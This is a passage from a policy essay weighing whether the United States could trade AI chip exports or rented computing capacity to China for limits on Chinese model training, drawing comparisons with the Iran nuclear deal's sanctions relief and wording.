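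A promise about military decisions does not require counting chips, and neither side has offered inspections. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the L.A. Times judged in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) that the talks had produced few tangible results. The exchanges on testing could still prepare for later limits by getting engineers from both countries used to working together, as Daley recommends.

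### Oil relief stops, but a delivered chip stays

Relief from oil sanctions gave Iran income over time, as it sold oil. When the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, Iran kept the money it had already earned but lost most of its future sales. A chip delivered to China, by contrast, would keep working after a deal collapsed.

Suppose the United States promises China 800,000 H200s in eight quarterly deliveries of 100,000. In return, China stays below an agreed training limit for those two years. After four deliveries, one side quits the deal.

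| After one year | China breaks off | The United States breaks off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips China keeps | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Chips China never receives | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| What the United States keeps | The benefit of one year of limits | The benefit of one year of limits |
| What China cannot recover | A year without its largest training runs | A year without its largest training runs |
| Limits on China from then on | None | None |

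The two columns are the same, so China would lose no more by breaking the deal than it would if it complied and the United States withdrew. China would then have enough new chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week.

China would also get most of the chips' computing power after the deal ended. If each chip lasted five years, to take an illustrative figure, the four lots would supply 2 million chip-years of computing over their lifetimes. By the end of the first year, when the deal ended, the lots would have run for four, three, two and one quarters and supplied 250,000 chip-years. The other seven-eighths would come later.

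China would keep the chips it had already received if an American president left the deal. This is bad for enforcement, but it would give China protection that Iran could not get in the Vienna talks. China could therefore sign a deal even if it did not trust the United States to stay in it.

Washington would keep some leverage too, because China's H200s would fall further behind each year as American companies installed newer models, so China would still want the next delivery. But after the eighth and last delivery, the United States would have nothing left to withhold, so the deliveries would have to continue for as long as the limits did.

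### Payments that can be stopped

Smaller lots would reduce what either side risked at each step. Quarterly deliveries are too far apart, because 100,000 chips can finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 29 days. China could take a delivery and complete a forbidden run two months before the next lot was due. Monthly lots of about 33,000, each sent only after inspectors had reported, would be safer, but China would still have 400,000 chips after a year.

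Rented computing power is much closer to oil relief. If Chinese companies rented the same 400,000 chips in data centres in Malaysia or the United States, an American order could cut them off within days. They would keep the 250,000 chip-years they had already used and any models they had trained, but lose the other 1.75 million. The provider could also see who its customers were and how many chips they used.

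The November rule makes such an offer more valuable. If the rule takes away most of the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, Washington could return it under a deal by issuing licences, which it could later revoke. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator later uses them for restricted customers, so a provider could not simply switch old chips to Chinese clients.

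Beijing would have two good objections to accepting limits in exchange for chips. First, its companies were renting these chips before November, so China would be accepting limits to regain access it had just lost. Second, the next American president could end that access at will, perhaps in the middle of a training run, as Trump ended Iran's sanctions relief in 2018.

Export licences that expire help less than they seem to, at least for chips that China buys, because expiry stops future shipments but chips already in China keep working. To change that, Nvidia would have to build chips that shut down unless they regularly received a new digital key. China's government would be unlikely to let its companies depend on chips that a rival could switch off.

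The United States could instead stop supplying repairs, spare parts and software updates, but this would take effect slowly. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, China would still have about 343,000 of its 400,000 after three years. Nvidia's software helps make the H200 useful for training, but existing versions would keep running.

A mix of rented computing capacity and delivered chips looks most workable. Most of what China received could be rented capacity, which it would risk losing if it cheated. A smaller number of delivered chips could insure it against an American exit. The split would depend on which government trusted the other less.

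Iran received sanctions relief in exchange for limits on its nuclear program, whereas giving China chips in exchange for limits would add to the computing power that the deal is meant to restrain. If the deal capped all of China's chips, Beijing would have no reason to sign unless the cap allowed it more chips than it could get without a deal. Washington would want the cap to leave China with fewer chips than it could get without one.

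A limit on training avoids this contradiction. China could have more chips in total, as long as it used the extra chips to run existing models for customers and not to train larger models. Inspectors could enforce this if the chips were kept in small groups with slow connections between them, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

Chips for running models may be the relief that Beijing wants least. CNA cites a July report in the technology publication The Information that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to give priority to Chinese chips for running models. That policy protects Huawei's sales and lets companies use American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest. A deal that was safe for Washington would instead supply American chips for running models and leave training to Chinese chips.

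### Who needs the bargain more

When Iran accepted the 2013 interim deal, it could not replace the oil buyers and banks it had lost. China, by contrast, is short of the best chips but can buy ordinary ones, make some of its own, and sell its other goods to most of the world.

China's chip industry is still far behind. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) said Chinese developers were still training their models on advanced Nvidia chips despite the controls. A Shanghai investor described the mood after the November rule as "worried". According to the same article, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. Huawei says its next chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early.

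Chinese officials have shown that they will accept a shortage to protect this industry, whereas Iran never refused permission to sell its oil. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance not to buy a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, according to a Financial Times story reported in Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. The H200s in Hong Kong are stronger evidence, because Beijing is turning away a far better chip that it could get without giving anything up.

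China might still accept a different offer. The H200 is an older chip, and Washington bans sales of the newer Blackwell generation. According to CNA's source, Chinese buyers were paying more than three times as much for Blackwell servers as for H200 servers. If Beijing will not freely take the H200 when no limits are attached, it will not accept limits to get it, so the opening American offer would probably have to include Blackwell chips.

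Chip sales that need no license also reduce what Washington could demand in return for chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that meets the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is about 15 times the value of the licensed chips Nvidia sold China in the quarter to October. These cards are much less useful for large training runs, but they can run models for customers, which a cautious deal would still allow.

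China can also put pressure on the United States. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In September 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Iran had no comparable leverage during the 2015 negotiations, though it gained some in 2026 when it closed the Strait of Hormuz.

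This limits how far Washington can raise the pressure. According to the L.A. Times, Trump avoided confronting Xi over AI in their first two meetings of 2026, partly because he did not want to endanger a technology boom that the American economy increasingly depends on. Bessent had spent months arguing for the rule on rented chips before Trump's team issued it.

Waiting could help either side. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Világgazdaság that China can catch up if it has enough time, and that the United States may greatly regret its policy in three years. If he is right, chip relief will lose most of its value and Washington should trade it soon. If Huawei stays short of fast memory, China will fall further behind and the relief will be worth more in 2028 than it is now. Wu has an interest in persuading Americans that the controls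 are failing, but Beijing's refusal of H200s suggests that its officials believe something similar.

A deal with China would have more commercial support in the United States than the Iran deal did. Nvidia lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 to China, and got it. A chip deal would therefore start with the backing of a powerful American company that wanted it to last. But that support is fragile, since Nvidia stopped the shipments within days of Huang's resignation.

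### The wording Beijing would need

Chinese officials describe the controls as an injustice, which makes it hard to present lifting them as a payment. After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests". On 1 December the ministry called the rule an attempt to suppress China's AI development, as quoted in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

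A government that talks this way cannot easily tell its public that it has accepted a cap to get the controls lifted. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has said that China sees proposed limits as "a trap". A cap on China alone would look even more like a trap, because it would fix in writing the American lead that Chinese officials accuse Washington of defending.

The commerce ministry also called on both sides to resolve their differences "through consultation and cooperation". That leaves room for two separate announcements, in which the United States corrects an unfair rule and China adopts its own safety policy. Some phrases that helped Iran's leaders in 2015 would suit this approach.

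| Wording of 2015 | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|
| "Voluntary measures" | Easy to copy, since Beijing could announce the cap as its own policy |
| Iran's "own long-term" plan | Weaker, because Iran's plan promised growth and a cap on training might have to tighten |
| "Sovereign rights" | Easy to copy, and already part of Chinese official language |
| "Reciprocal commitments" | Possible in form; Bessent has said he wants "balance and reciprocity" |
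| No precedent for other states | Little use, though China might want a promise that its other industries will not face similar caps |
| "Right to nuclear energy" | None, because no treaty gives a right to chips or AI |
| Treatment like other non-nuclear-weapon states | None, because no treaty divides states into classes for AI |

The last two gaps matter most. Iran could look forward to the same status as Germany and Japan, but China compares itself with the United States. Its equivalent would be a date after which it could train models as freely as American companies do. American critics would attack that date as a sunset, and they would have better reason to than in Iran's case, because China would have made no permanent promise that still applied after the limits ended.

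The deal improved Iran's legal standing by ending the Security Council's ban on Iranian enrichment. The United States also could not offer China a similar gain, because there is no such ban on Chinese chips.

### Four ways to use the chips

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which also opposed the Iran deal, wants no chip relief. The best argument for this is that chips cannot be recovered once they are delivered. Inspectors may not be able to check how data centres use their chips until about 2031, so any relief before then would be given in exchange for limits that China might not be keeping. The United States also has a large lead in making chips. Selling China 800,000 H200s would give it almost as much computing power as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count.

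The argument is strong against selling chips for money, as Washington did in 2025 and 2026, but weaker against trading them for limits, because refusing all relief leaves China free to train whatever it can. If Washington will never lift its controls, it cannot use them to get China to accept limits, and smuggling already weakens the controls.

A proposal in the online magazine AI Frontiers would tie American chip sales to the quality of China's own chips, without a treaty. Washington would let Nvidia sell chips about as good as Huawei's, or slightly better, and raise the limit as Huawei's chips improved. Chinese companies would gain little capability they could not get at home, and the money they paid Nvidia would not go to Huawei. The arrangement would require no data centre inspections, and the Commerce Department could change the limit at any time.

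The orders for 3 million weaker Nvidia cards suggest that Chinese companies would buy such chips. But Beijing already stops American chips from displacing Chinese ones by rationing imports and reserving part of the work for domestic suppliers. If Beijing kept doing this, the American chips would add to China's computing power and Huawei would lose few customers. Pegging also doesn't limit what China trains, so it is a policy for competing with China rather than an alternative way to reduce the danger from powerful models.

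One-sided limits in return for relief would at least address that danger in one country. The best political argument for them is that American leaders have refused to slow their own companies, so a limit on China may be the only kind they would accept, and an imperfect cap on the second-largest developer could still be better than none. China would get chips it cannot make, and American companies would keep their lead. The Iran deal shows that a proud government will sometimes accept unequal limits if the relief is large and the wording is respectful.

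But China has less need to accept such terms than Iran did, and there is no earlier treaty to justify them. China would also fall further behind each year it kept the deal, while American companies trained without limits. The relief would have to grow to make up for this, and that would weaken the limits or give China more to keep if it left.

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would put the same limits on the United States and China, so China would not need to be paid in chips. China's government would not have to explain to its public why it alone was restricted, and each country would learn as much from inspections as it revealed. Neither would fall behind the other by complying. Stopping only Chinese companies from building AI also makes little sense if the danger is that nobody can control it.

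Washington is the main obstacle to mutual caps. In September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he preferred not to cooperate closely with China while America was ahead. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent went further and called American laboratories' lead "our shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). On that view, a limit on American companies would make the country less safe even if China kept to the same limit.

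Supporters of these four policies disagree partly about things that can be measured. Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 will show whether chip relief keeps its value, and therefore whether the United States loses bargaining power by waiting. Chinese purchases will show whether American chips replace Huawei's or add to them, and the case for pegged sales depends mostly on the answer. Trials of monitoring equipment in working data centres, with engineers trying to cheat, would show how soon either kind of cap could be verified.

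They also disagree about whether an American lead protects anyone. Bessent's argument works for cyberattacks, where a better American model might find and fix a weakness before a Chinese one exploits it. It works much less well for a model its developers cannot control, because building such a model first does not protect anyone from it. People who worry mostly about Chinese attackers have reason to prefer no relief or a one-sided cap, and those who worry mostly about losing control, limits on both countries.
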